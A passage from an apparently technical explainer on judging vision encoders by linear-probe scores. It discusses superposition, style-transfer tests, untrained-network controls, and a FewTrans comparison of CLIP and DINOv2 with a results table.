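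A low score can also mislead, because a network may store more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Each concept then has its own direction, but activity from the others interferes with a linear probe's output. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a linear representation. They suggest also testing whether a probe still works when the visual style changes. Predictions from a probe on DINOv3's averaged patch features had a correlation of 0.91 with the true positions in the style it was trained on and 0.65 in a new one. This test also needs the untrained control, because a probe on the untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than one on the pretrained version.

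### What to report beside the score

A comparison from FewTrans shows what the extra information can change. In the benchmark's main table, CLIP beats DINOv2-base on CIFAR-100, but only CLIP's score draws on the class names. The table below adds CLIP's scores without them:

| Dataset | CLIP with class names | CLIP image encoder | DINOv2-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 94.9% | 88.0% | 93.0% |
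| Aircraft | 78.8% | 70.7% | 70.3% |
| Plant diseases | 77.2% | 83.7% | 91.8% |
| Fungi | 54.8% | 58.9% | 74.9% |
| Average of ten datasets | 82.7% | 81.0% | 85.3% |

To support a claim about adaptation, a report should give a probe score and a fine-tuned score for every encoder, and state what information each method used. Without class names, CLIP trails DINOv2 by 5 points on CIFAR-100. With class names and no labelled images, CLIP scores 92.9%, and the labels add only 2 points. Luo and colleagues give a linear-probe score for CLIP but not for DINOv2, so we can't tell from their benchmark whether a probe would rank the two encoders the same way. If users will meet images unlike the labelled ones, the report also needs a shifted test set.

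A claim about how a model will do on other images should be based on its score on each dataset, with the margin of error. CLIP with class names leads DINOv2 on six of the ten datasets but trails by 2.6 points on average, because it does so badly on fungi and plant diseases. Luo and colleagues attribute this to rare class names, such as the Latin names of mushrooms. The names can't be the whole explanation, since CLIP's image encoder alone, which doesn't use them, is 16 points behind DINOv2 on fungi. The image encoder leads only on aircraft, by 0.4 points, well within the margin of error.

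To check for learned structure, a report should include untrained copies of both encoders and a raw-pixel baseline, all with the same draws and a tuned penalty. FewTrans includes none of these. Reverse predictivity is also easy to compute for class labels. The best linear prediction of an image's features from its label is the class average, so reverse predictivity is the share of feature variance that lies between class averages. On CIFAR-100 it can't exceed the share of variance in the 99 largest principal components, because 100 class averages differ in at most 99 independent directions. Computing it takes the labels of the whole dataset but no further passes through the encoder. If an encoder far outscores its untrained copy but only a few percent of its feature variance lies between classes, the probe relies on learned structure that is a minor part of what the encoder represents.
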